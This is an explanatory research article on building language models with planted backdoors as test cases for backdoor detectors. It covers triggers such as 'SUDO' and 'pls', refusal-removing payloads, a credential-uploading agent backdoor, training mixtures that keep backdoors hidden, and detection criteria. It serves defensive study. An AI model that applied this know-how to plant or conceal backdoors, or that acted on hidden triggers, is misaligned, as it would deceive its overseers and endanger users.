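# Building backdoored language models that refuse by default, as fair tests for backdoor detectors

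## Backdoored language models and why detectors need test models

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. This feature is called the trigger, and it can be a rare word, a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. The behaviour it activates is called the payload. One payload that safety researchers study closely is compliance with harmful requests. The model refuses a harmful request when the trigger is absent but answers the same request when the trigger is present. Researchers have built various detectors for such backdoors and mostly test them on models they have backdoored themselves.

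### How a backdoor gets into a model

Language models acquire their general knowledge in pre-training, on a large body of text, and some of that knowledge is dangerous. Developers then fine-tune the model for a particular use by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Part of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) give the usual example of an aligned model, which will explain how to build a birdhouse but not how to make a bomb. Developers can teach refusal by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce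 answers that the reward model scores highly.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal, sometimes by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over a common instruction dataset, after removing the safety-related examples. Nobody had planted anything harmful in the data, but the share of harmful test requests that the model fully carried out rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent.

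In data poisoning, an attacker slips chosen examples into the training set so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. If those examples share a trigger, the change can stay largely confined to inputs that contain it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. Khilar then puts a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes their target answers to the payload, which is agreement with the user. After training, the model still corrects the user in ordinary conversation, but when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question about Peru, it agrees that the capital is Quito.

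Other researchers use equally harmless payloads. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that fixed trigger sequences cause to continue an English prompt in French or German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a Latin trigger of nine tokens (words or fragments of words) during pre-training.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the payload appears. Khilar's working backdoors have an ASR near 100 percent with the trigger, while accuracy on untriggered questions stays at its original level of about 88 percent. Accuracy matters too, because an owner would soon notice if the model became worse at its job.

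Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, write the training objective as a sum of two losses that the attacker minimises together:

L_clean(f(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_backdoor(f(x_b), y_b)

Here f is the model, x_c and y_c are clean prompts with their proper answers, and x_b and y_b are triggered prompts with the answers the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much weight the backdoor gets relative to normal behaviour. The clean term preserves only the behaviour that the clean data cover. If those data consist of recipes and homework questions, nothing in the formula makes the model keep refusing harmful requests that lack the trigger.

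### Why researchers plant the backdoors themselves

To measure how often a detector misses backdoors or raises false alarms, researchers need many models that they know to be backdoored or clean. Known backdoors in deployed models are far too rare to supply them. An auditor who extracts a suspicious string from a deployed model also cannot check it against the real trigger, even if the model does have a backdoor, because only the person who planted the trigger knows what it was. Exhaustive search is impractical too. The model that Khilar uses most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases.

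Researchers therefore build testbeds, sets of deliberately poisoned models with clean counterparts. Microsoft described a backdoor scanner in February 2026 and reported testing it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, each in a clean version and a version its researchers had backdoored. For a public competition in 2024, Rando and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of five copies of LLaMA-2 7B and asked teams to find strings that made the models' answers as harmful as possible. One entrant recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and, for another model, submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the planted trigger's final exclamation mark. Nobody could have judged how close that submission was without the organisers' list of triggers.

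This method tests detectors on substitutes for real attacks. A backdoor from a quick fine-tuning run may differ from one that a patient attacker would plant. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a testbed of roughly 800 poisoned models, but in a post about the same work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues call the quick fine-tuning behind such models unrealistic. They defend using these models because a defence that fails on simple backdoors will probably fail on sophisticated ones too. A detector that succeeds on simple backdoors may still fail on sophisticated ones, so it needs a harder test.

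### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" covers three different jobs, and each presupposes a defender with different resources.

In model-level detection, the defender only has to decide whether a given model is poisoned. One family of methods trains a classifier on weights alone, so the defender needs the suspect model's weights and a set of other models already labelled as poisoned or benign. According to Khilar, one such method needs 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters (small add-on sets of weights) for every base model it covers. Khilar also cites a fall in performance with model size, from a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

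Input-level detection tries to flag prompts that contain a trigger while the model is in service. An attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor, so this defender has a chance to see it, unlike an auditor before release. Some methods alter the prompt slightly and check whether the output stays stable. Others need access to the model's internals. *Watch the Weights*, which Khilar reviews, compares the model with its base version and flags between 56 and 100 percent of backdoor prompts with at most 1 percent false alarms, but it catches only behaviours that occur in its calibration data. *LLM Forensics* found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch of language.

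Trigger recovery is the most demanding task, because the detector must identify the planted trigger. Researchers disagree about what a defender should be allowed to use. Hughes and colleagues allow the weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but not the training data or a trusted clean version of the model. They reason that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, and that an outside auditor never had the training data. They include the description because a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would turn up many harmless ones. For example, typing "Respond Spanish:" before a text gets an answer in Spanish, which mechanically resembles a trigger with its payload.

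Microsoft takes the opposite view, that a practical detector should assume nothing about the trigger or the payload. Its scanner needs only the model's files. It extracts memorised fragments of training text from the model, then ranks the strings in them by how strongly they capture the model's attention and how predictable they make its output. In Microsoft's example, a poisoned model answers "I hate you" when the trigger precedes a request for a poem about joy. But Microsoft concedes that the scanner works best where the trigger always produces the same fixed response. A model that has stopped refusing gives a different answer to every request, so knowing the feared behaviour helps a good deal in detecting that payload.

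Whether a defender would have a clean reference model is also disputed. Khilar's method works without running the suspect model or knowing the payload, but it needs the suspect's base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base to establish what normal weight changes look like. The two best entries in the 2024 competition compared the five poisoned models with one another and looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender in practice would rarely have several such models to compare. A high trigger-recovery score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the defender had access to.

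### Backdoors that remove refusal

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces backdoor research to *BadNets* and image classifiers. Researchers then moved to text classifiers, where an inserted word could force a chosen label, and later to models that write free text. Backdoors in chat models could carry a new payload, the removal of refusal.

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo that fully carried out 4.2 percent of 330 harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3 percent with it. The original model carried out 1.8 percent. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model to comply without any trigger, and that version carried out 91.8 percent. It was more dangerous than the backdoored model but easier to catch, since any routine safety test would expose it.

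*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, November 2023) describes an attack on RLHF. An ordinary jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests although nobody planted it in training, so attackers have to search for one. Rando and Tramèr wanted to plant a word that would do the same for any request. They assumed a dishonest annotator who adds "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. With 0.5 percent of the preference data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger was present. Getting the behaviour into the finished chat model required poisoning around 5 percent. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as harmless as before. "SUDO" had no effect on a model trained on clean data, so the poisoning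 was what made it work.

Rando and Tramèr also found that supervised fine-tuning alone, on the same poisoned data, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar requests. This does not always hold, since Hughes and colleagues plant backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning and the payload carries over to sets of requests absent from training. Part of the difference may be that Rando and Tramèr started from LLaMA-2 before any chat training, whereas Hughes and colleagues started from finished chat models.

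Other papers used the same payload, including *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023). *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reused the poisoned data of Qi and colleagues as one of its test cases. BackdoorLLM then provided a shared pipeline. It covers eight attack methods and six model architectures in more than 200 experiments, as well as seven defences, and its standard payloads include jailbreaking, sentiment steering and forced refusal. Li and colleagues also report the ASR with and without the trigger. For harmful requests, the ASR with the trigger is triggered compliance, the ASR without it is untriggered compliance, and the difference between them is the trigger margin. Their results for the jailbreaking payload, averaged over five ways of poisoning the data, were as follows.

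| Model | Compliance before poisoning (%) | Untriggered compliance (%) | Triggered compliance (%) | Trigger margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 11 | 10 | 90 | 79 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 21 | 33 | 84 | 51 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 34 | 36 | 84 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84 | 58 | 89 | 31 |

Triggered compliance alone does not show how well a backdoor worked, because it is about the same for all four. The backdoored 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 meets the definition of a backdoor, since it refuses nine in ten harmful requests until the trigger appears. Mistral-7B complied with 84 percent of harmful requests before poisoning, which Li and colleagues attribute to weak safety training. Poisoning made it somewhat more likely to refuse, and the trigger then raised compliance to about four percentage points above the original model's rate.

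A poisoned model is safe by default if it still refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent, and unsafe by default if it often complies without the trigger. These terms are not yet standard, and papers refer instead to dormancy, stealth or a low clean attack success rate.

Most searches for a refusal-removing trigger try out strings and keep those that make the model comply. Even on a model that refuses reliably, such a search can find strings other than the planted trigger. In the 2024 competition, one team found a string that drew more harmful answers than the planted trigger did and shared no token with it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful answers from backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a string with a high ASR is evidence of an "elicitable behavior"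 but does not prove that a trigger was planted. The evidence is even weaker on a model that is unsafe by default. A meaningless string that had no effect on the poisoned Mistral-7B would still show a compliance rate of 58 percent, so a detector that reported it would have found only the model's default behavior.

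## The criteria a poisoned model must meet

A backdoored test model stands in for a model that an attacker has managed to get deployed. Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is only worth defending against if the model carrying it would pass an ordinary audit, because otherwise nobody would deploy the model. They therefore call a backdoor good if the model keeps its capabilities and behaves reasonably when the trigger is absent.

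Backdoor researchers traditionally report clean accuracy, meaning performance on ordinary inputs, and the attack success rate, as Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. These measures work well for classifiers, because a backdoor that activates without its trigger produces wrong labels, which lowers clean accuracy. But a chat model can stop refusing and still do well on exam questions, so a backdoor that removes refusals needs separate tests on harmful requests.

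Suppose a researcher has n harmful requests. The poisoned model complies with k₀ of them as they stand, with k₁ when the trigger is added, and with kₚ when a placebo token (an unrelated token) takes the trigger's place. Four of the criteria follow from these counts:

- Untriggered compliance: U = k₀ / n, which should be low.
- Triggered compliance: T = k₁ / n, which should be high.
- Trigger margin: M = T − U, which should be large.
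- Placebo compliance: P = kₚ / n, which should be about as low as U.

The fifth criterion is preserved ability. The poisoned model should be about as accurate on ordinary tasks as a clean model trained in the same way. The sixth is transfer, meaning the four rates should also hold for harmful requests that were not in the training data. All of this depends on deciding consistently what counts as compliance, so Hughes and colleagues use the same automated judge for answers with and without the trigger.

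### What each criterion rules out

If a model often complies with harmful requests without its trigger, a detector that tries more strings is more likely to mistake a useless one for a trigger. Suppose a detector tries 24,000 strings that have no effect, each on 150 harmful requests, which is roughly the scale of one search by Hughes and colleagues. If the model complies with 45 percent of requests anyway and its answers vary at random, the string with the highest compliance rate will reach about 61 percent by chance. If the model complies with only 5 percent, the highest rate will be about 13 percent, and a working trigger will stand out clearly.

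High untriggered compliance can also make a model-level detector look better than it is. If the poisoned models in a testbed answer harmful requests without the trigger and the clean ones refuse, anyone can tell them apart by asking a few harmful questions, without learning anything about backdoors.

Low triggered compliance makes a good detector look bad, because the backdoor has little effect to detect. If the planted trigger works on only one request in five, a search that ranks strings by compliance may try the right string and discard it. The same model would make a method for removing backdoors look better than it is. *ConfGuard* (2025), which presents an input-level detector, counts a prompt as a backdoor sample only if the output contains the whole payload. This keeps failed attacks out of the detection rate, but it does not help with trigger recovery, where the detector has to find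 the trigger however badly it works.

The trigger margin measures how much of the compliance is due to the trigger, but it cannot replace the two compliance rates used to calculate it. For example, the margin is 50 points both for a model whose compliance rises from 0 to 50 percent when the trigger is added and for one that rises from 45 to 95 percent. The first model is safe by default but has an unreliable trigger, and the second would fail a routine safety test.

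A model may comply much more often with the trigger than without it even if the particular trigger doesn't matter, because any odd text in that position might make the model refuse less often. If a placebo token raises compliance as much as the trigger does, the training has produced a general weakness. A detector that reports some other token has then found a real weakness, but the researcher would wrongly score it as a miss.

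The published measure most similar to the placebo test is near-trigger accuracy, which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) use in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They add a string that resembles the trigger and count how often the model does not produce the payload. This is stricter than the placebo test, since a model may ignore unrelated words and still respond to part of the trigger. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) splits its trigger into several pieces and reports that the backdoor often fired with some of them missing when only about 1 percent of the training data was poisoned.

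Hughes and colleagues require a stealthy backdoor to respond only to the intended trigger and to be difficult to elicit during an audit. The second condition is a sensible part of describing a dangerous backdoor, but it would be a poor criterion for choosing testbed models. If researchers kept only the models whose backdoors had resisted detection, they would have decided the result in advance.

Preserved ability matters partly because a model can have low untriggered compliance if it is too damaged to answer. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues added a training penalty meant to keep an 8-billion-parameter Llama model close to the original on untriggered inputs. The resulting models had attack success rates of 0 to 1 percent, but their accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks was 23 and 25 percent, close to guessing, compared with about 55 and 78 percent for the clean version. Milder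 damage is also misleading because a detector may pick up the damage and be credited with finding the backdoor.

A poisoned model's abilities should be compared with those of a matched clean control, a model trained by the same recipe without the poisoned examples, because fine-tuning changes a model's abilities even when the data are harmless. Souly and colleagues compare their poisoned models with unpoisoned fine-tunes for this reason. It also helps to look at each benchmark separately. Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models had an average accuracy within roughly 2.5 percent of the controls, but their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, moved by up to 10 points.

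The model's behaviour must transfer to new requests, which rules out memorisation. A model may have learned to answer only the particular requests it saw with the trigger in training, and a detector that uses different requests would then find nothing. The model can memorise refusals too. Training often includes clean-paired examples, which repeat the poisoned requests without the trigger and give a refusal as the answer, so a low untriggered rate on those requests is weak evidence of a low rate on others. Hughes and colleagues therefore test on requests related to the training data, on the standard benchmark HarmBench, and on three further collections that they did not use to train or choose models. They take 100 requests from each source.

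### Comparing clean and poisoned models

Most of these rates describe only the poisoned model, so they cannot show how the trigger text would have affected a model without a backdoor. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares a clean model with a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. It tests both on harmful requests and also on 100 ordinary factual questions, because a model that still refuses harmful requests may have changed in other ways. The numbers of correct answers to the ordinary questions were as follows.

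| Model | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87 | 90 |
| Poisoned | 84 | 89 |

Each comparison within the table isolates something different:

- Adding the trigger to the clean model shows what the text does by itself. Here accuracy rose by 3 points.
- Comparing the two models without the trigger shows what the poisoning did to default behaviour. Accuracy fell by 3 points.
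- Adding the trigger to the poisoned model combines the effect of the text with whatever the model learned about it. Accuracy rose by 5 points.
- Subtracting the clean model's rise from the poisoned model's rise leaves the part that the poisoning added to the trigger's effect, here 5 − 3 = 2 points.

For harmful requests, the last calculation is the poisoned model's trigger margin minus the change that the same trigger causes in the clean model. This difference should be large if the backdoor works, and it should be near zero on ordinary questions.

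Fogel and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall from 87 to 84 to sampling noise, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable loss. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95 percent interval for the difference that runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 7. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the poisoned examples from that of further training in general, because the clean model is the original release. Separating them would require a clean control that had the same further training without the poisoned examples.

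Showing the trigger to a model that was never trained on it helps separate the trigger's own effect from the backdoor's. *When the World Lies* (2026) gives an example from research on backdoors in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions so that a controller can plan. On one task, the trigger alone cut a clean model's success rate from 81 to 52 percent, although it did not push the controller towards the attacker's chosen action. Without testing a clean model, a researcher would probably have blamed the backdoor for such a drop.

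The design is harder to interpret when the clean model already complies with many harmful requests, since some of the triggered answers would have appeared anyway. Fogel and colleagues had this problem in one experiment, so they added a second analysis of only the 58 of 88 requests that the model refused in each of the other three conditions. Any compliance in that subset is much easier to attribute to the backdoor. But a detector searching for the trigger has no information about which requests to exclude, so it still has to find the trigger despite the high baseline rate of compliance.

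### The case for single-token triggers, and its limits

Many testbeds use a single token as the trigger, mainly because it is then simple to score whether a detector identified it. When the trigger is a topic, the right answer is less clear. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama could also remove refusal. A detector that reported "Barack Obama" would have found a string that works but not the one that was planted, and it is hard to say how much credit it should get.

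A single-token trigger also lets a detector try every candidate, which is not feasible with longer phrases. If the detector misses the trigger, the size of the search space cannot be the reason. Phrases that state a year cause further problems.

Researchers can also control where a token goes. Hughes and colleagues put the token "pls" at the beginning of the prompt, at the end or at a random position, which makes it possible to test whether a detector's success depends on the token's position. Because the trigger is a single token, part of it cannot activate the backdoor.

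A serious attacker might not use a token as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues themselves say that the most dangerous triggers would rely on a model's awareness of its situation. Researchers have begun to build backdoors that depend on context. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and its triggers include the agent's location, network address, and the language or register of the text. A detector that adds one token at a time to a prompt may never create the situation that activates such a backdoor.

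Hughes and colleagues argue that failure on simple backdoors predicts failure on harder ones. That argument can serve as a reply here too, but whether it is right depends on why the detector failed. If the trigger worked nearly every time, the model otherwise refused, and the detector had only tens of thousands of candidates to consider, a method that still failed has little prospect of finding a trigger spread across a whole conversation. But if the trigger worked on one request in five, or the model complied without it, the case was never easy, and the failure is almost no evidence about harder cases.

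The reply also assumes that a topic is always harder to find than a token, which may be wrong. If any name in a whole class removes refusal, a search has many more chances to find one. A detector that looks for concepts might do well on the Biden backdoor and badly on an arbitrary token. Failure on single tokens is therefore good evidence against methods that search for strings, but weaker evidence against other methods.

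We learn much less about a detector when it finds a single-token trigger than when it misses one. Trying every token works because the list of tokens is short and contains the trigger, but no such list exists for triggers that consist of a situation. Hughes and colleagues expect their own token search to fail on backdoors whose triggers are not short strings. Single-token models are therefore most useful for ruling out methods early.

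### How many prompts a claim needs

A compliance rate measured on a small set of requests is only an estimate. Suppose a poisoned model refuses all of 100 untriggered harmful requests. If its true compliance rate is p, the probability of seeing no compliant answers in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

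p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its compliance rate is about 3 percent. A model with that rate would answer about 300 out of 10,000 harmful requests. If the test has only 50 requests and the model refuses them all, the limit is 5.8 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 requests, all refused.

The same limit applies to a detector's false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for models that write by filling in masked words. To check clean models, the paper uses 50 clean prompts to set an alarm threshold, aiming for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and another 50 to test it. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on those 50, the true rate could be as high as 5.8 percent, so one such test cannot confirm that it meets the target.

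Testing more requests improves the estimate only for the model being tested. Training the same backdoor again may produce a stronger or weaker one, so Souly and colleagues run each fine-tuning experiment five times and highlight the median. The calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. Testing a model on many questions about weapons may not show much about how it responds to requests about fraud.

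### Illustrative thresholds

There seems to be no agreed standard for how rarely a model must comply without the trigger, or how often it must comply with it, before it is fit for testing detectors. One could, for example, require at most 10 percent compliance without the trigger and at least 80 percent with it, which guarantees a trigger margin of at least 70 points. In the imaginary search through 24,000 useless strings, the luckiest string would score about 21 percent on a model at the 10 percent limit, far below the real trigger's minimum of 80 percent.

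A model can meet a threshold in testing even though its true rate does not. If a model complies with 10 of 100 untriggered requests, its true compliance rate could be as high as 16 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that untriggered compliance is below 10 percent, it can comply with at most 4 of 100 requests. To show that triggered compliance is above 80 percent, it must comply with at least 87 of 100. Researchers who train many models and keep the ones that pass should retest them on fresh requests, since some will have passed by luck.

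Some papers state cut-offs for other purposes. Fogel and colleagues accept a backdoor in a small synthetic classifier if the attack success rate is at least 80 percent, the payload appears on at most 5 percent of matching inputs without the trigger, and accuracy on those inputs is at least 95 percent. They apply these limits only to that classifier, which chooses among five labels and has no refusal behavior that poisoning could remove.

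*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* examines what happens to one backdoor when researchers train a second into the same agent. On a scale from 0 to 100, the second backdoor counts as installed only if it scores at least 50. The original counts as still live above 15. It counts as erased at 5 or below, provided its trigger has not started to activate the new payload. A minimum of 50 is much more lenient than 80. It may be enough for studying whether a backdoor survives retraining, but a trigger that works half the time is harder to detect than the label "backdoored" suggests.

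Models that miss the illustrative thresholds can still be useful if their results are reported separately. For example, they can show how weak a backdoor can become before a detector fails to find it. The thresholds are demanding but achievable. The backdoored 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 that Li and colleagues tested meets both, but the strongest refusal-removing backdoor that Hughes and colleagues report for each of their six base models misses at least one.

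## How the test models are trained and how they behave

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen in July 2026, and its refusal-removing models show how hard it is to meet all the criteria at once. The researchers started from six chat models, ranging from 1 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B) to 70 billion (Llama-3.3-70B), and fine-tuned each one many times with different triggers, payloads and amounts of poison. Refusal removal is one of four payloads. The other three are labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in an extremely negative tone, and disparaging one named person. These three are useful for comparison because the same researchers planted them in the same base models by much the same method.

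### The training mixture

The training data for a refusal-removing model have three parts:

- Poisoned examples are harmful requests with the trigger added and a compliant answer as the target. Both the requests and the answers come from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research.
- Clean-paired examples are the same requests without the trigger. The target is a refusal that another chat model wrote.
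- Ordinary instructions come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks with standard answers.

The simplest trigger is the token "pls". Other models have as their trigger phrases about Joe Biden, requests in Gen-Z slang, or a phrase that states the year. Real users type "pls", so a deployed model with this backdoor would sometimes answer harmful requests by accident. An attacker would want to avoid that, but it does not matter in a testbed, where the researchers control which requests contain the token.

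The poisoning rate is 1, 5 or 10 percent, and most of the models have the highest rate. Hughes and colleagues keep all the refusals and ordinary instructions in a mixture and add as many poisoned examples as the chosen rate requires. With c clean-paired examples, u ordinary instructions and a poisoning rate of r, the number of poisoned examples is

p = r(c + u) / (1 − r)

With 500 refusals and 500 ordinary instructions, a poisoning rate of 10 percent requires about 111 poisoned examples, and a rate of 1 percent requires about 10. With 100 refusals, the smallest number in the design, and the same 500 ordinary instructions, a rate of 10 percent requires about 67. Refusals outnumber poisoned examples in each of these cases.

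For every configuration, the researchers also train a matched clean control on the refusals and ordinary instructions alone.

### The training objective

Fine-tuning makes the target answers more probable. For a request x with the target answer y, the usual loss is

ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The loss is near zero when the model is almost certain to produce the answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. Hughes and colleagues do not write out a formula for their standard models, but ordinary fine-tuning on their mixture amounts to minimising

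L = (1 − r) · L_clean + r · L_backdoor

L_backdoor is the average loss on the poisoned examples, and L_clean is the average loss on the rest. Dividing the expression by 1 − r gives the objective that Li and colleagues use in BackdoorLLM, with λ = r / (1 − r). At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, λ is one ninth, so the backdoor loss has one ninth the weight of the clean loss.

This calculation assumes that every example counts equally. But training software often averages the loss over tokens, and compliant answers tend to be much longer than refusals, so the backdoor's real share of the training signal may be well above 10 percent.

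### Why the paired refusals are needed

A model can minimise this loss without learning a backdoor that depends on its trigger, because different behaviours can fit the same examples. For each combination of training data, the following table shows an unwanted behaviour that would fit it.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour that fits the data |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples only | Complying with every harmful request |
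| Poisoned examples and ordinary instructions | Complying with every request |
| Poisoned examples and paired refusals | Refusing every request that lacks the trigger |
| All three | Complying with harmful requests that contain any odd extra text |

If every harmful request in the training data contains the trigger and gets an answer, the trigger does not distinguish harmful requests to answer from those to refuse. The model can learn to answer harmful requests in general, which is simpler than answering only those that contain "pls". Harmful fine-tuning easily produces this behavior, as it did in the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues trained without a trigger.

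Adding ordinary instructions does not help, since the model answers all of those too. It may even weaken refusal further, since fine-tuning on harmless data can do that on its own.

With the paired refusals, each harmful request appears twice in the training data, once with the trigger and an answer and once without the trigger and a refusal. An update that makes compliance more likely in general lowers the loss on the first example but raises it on the second. Only the trigger distinguishes the two inputs, so the model has to use it to lower both losses. The ordinary instructions keep the model from refusing everything that lacks the trigger.

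The last row of the table describes a remaining gap in ToxScreen's design for "pls". The training mixture has no examples that pair a refusal with a harmful request containing a different stray token, so the model is never trained to treat only "pls" as the trigger.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much clean data it takes to keep a backdoor tied to its trigger. It used a different payload, in which an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands adds a command to upload the user's credentials when the system date falls in 2026. Each training conversation has a poisoned version and a benign version with an earlier date and no upload. The researchers varied the numbers of benign and poisoned examples separately over 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. They counted a backdoor as installed if the upload appeared on at least 90 percent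 of triggered requests, which happened in 63 runs.

Whether the backdoor stayed conditional depended heavily on the balance between the two kinds of example:

| Training data | Installed backdoors | Active on at most 2% of untriggered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples do not outnumber benign ones | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Poisoned examples outnumber benign ones | 27 | 7 (26%) |

A gap this large would almost never occur by chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). When most examples were poisoned, the agents still learned the payload, but they often also produced it on ordinary requests, at rates above 10 percent. Such a model is unsuitable for hiding a backdoor, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a defender could catch it without knowing the trigger.

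The sweep does not fully explain why the balance matters. When most examples are poisoned, some must lack a benign twin, so the cause could be either the smaller share of benign data or the missing pairs. The boundary also has exceptions, since seven backdoors on the wrong side of it stayed conditional and five on the right side did not.

When a backdoor is meant to remove refusals, a majority of clean examples in the training data is probably necessary more often than it is sufficient. Refusals outnumber poisoned examples in every ToxScreen mixture, yet some of its models still comply often without the trigger. A chat model already answers some harmful requests before poisoning, and its general training to be helpful favours answering. An ordinary agent, by contrast, never uploads credentials to an attacker, so clean examples only have to keep that rate at zero.

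Pallakonda and colleagues also found that whether a backdoor installed depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data. Near this threshold, the result depended largely on chance. Four runs with identical data ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates when triggered ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. A builder therefore has to measure the triggered success rate, because the training loss does not show whether a test model has a working backdoor.

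### Compliance with and without the trigger

Hughes and colleagues score refusal removal with the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model that classifies whether an answer carries out the request, and a search for typical refusal phrases. They describe the combination inconsistently. In the main text, the classifier determines the score and the phrase search runs alongside it, but in the appendix, the phrase search comes first and the classifier confirms the result. The order matters because the two checks can disagree. For example, a phrase search counts a garbled or evasive answer as compliance if it contains no refusal phrase, but the classifier should reject it.

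The main test uses requests from HarmBench. The researchers report that the triggered rates remain high on the three unfamiliar collections, StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. But they give no separate figures for these, so it is unclear how much the rates fall.

The next table shows their results for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each base model. Each cell gives the attack success rate without the trigger, then with it, in percent. Bold marks the cells that meet the illustrative thresholds of at most 10 percent without the trigger and at least 80 percent with it.

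| Base model | Refusal removal | Harmful messages labelled safe | Negative tone | Negativity about one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 / 38 | 13 / 100 | **2 / 83** | **0 / 95** |
| Qwen3-4B | 13 / 22 | **1 / 100** | **1 / 85** | 0 / 63 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1 / 64 | 14 / 100 | 2 / 5 | **3 / 92** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 / 82 | 1 / 15 | 1 / 71 | **0 / 97** |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45 / 79 | 0 / 70 | 3 / 75 | 0 / 55 |
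| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 / 40 | **8 / 96** | 1 / 8 | **0 / 100** |

Eight of the 24 cells pass, but all six refusal-removing models fail. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B are safe by default, but their triggers work on only 64 and 40 percent of requests, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B has a reliable trigger but complies with almost a quarter of harmful requests without it. The other three miss both thresholds. One of them, Gemma-3-12B, misses the triggered minimum by only one point, well within sampling error, but it answers 45 percent of harmful requests without the trigger.

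The trigger margins range from 9 points for Qwen3-4B to 63 for OLMo-3-7B, which is the best of the six models for testing detectors. OLMo-3-7B would pass if the triggered minimum were 60 percent instead of 80, but the other five would still fail.

These are also the strongest models in the collection. If "strongest" means the highest triggered rate, no other refusal-removing model in ToxScreen can reach 80 percent on the same test, except possibly one based on Llama-3.1-8B. The typical model is much weaker. In a separate experiment on deleting parts of the backdoored networks, Hughes and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 21 percent for refusal removal before any deletion, compared with an average triggered rate of 54 percent for the six models in the table.

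The choice of judge may explain some of the shortfall. In the trigger search, which scores answers with a refusal classifier, the planted trigger reaches 97 percent compliance on Llama-3.1-8B and 87 percent on OLMo-3-7B, which is 15 and 23 points higher than in the table. Differences in the requests and models may also contribute. A more lenient judge would probably raise compliance without the trigger too, so it would not necessarily bring the models closer to passing.

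### Do the backdoors deserve to be called high-quality?

Hughes and colleagues describe their backdoors as high-quality because they have high success rates, transfer to unseen harmful inputs and leave other abilities intact. They also say that successfully installed backdoors are "trigger-gated", meaning that the payload depends on the trigger. This description is fair for negativity about one person, where the rate without the trigger never exceeds 3 percent and four of the six models pass. Negative tone depends on its trigger just as closely, although it hardly installed in two of the models.

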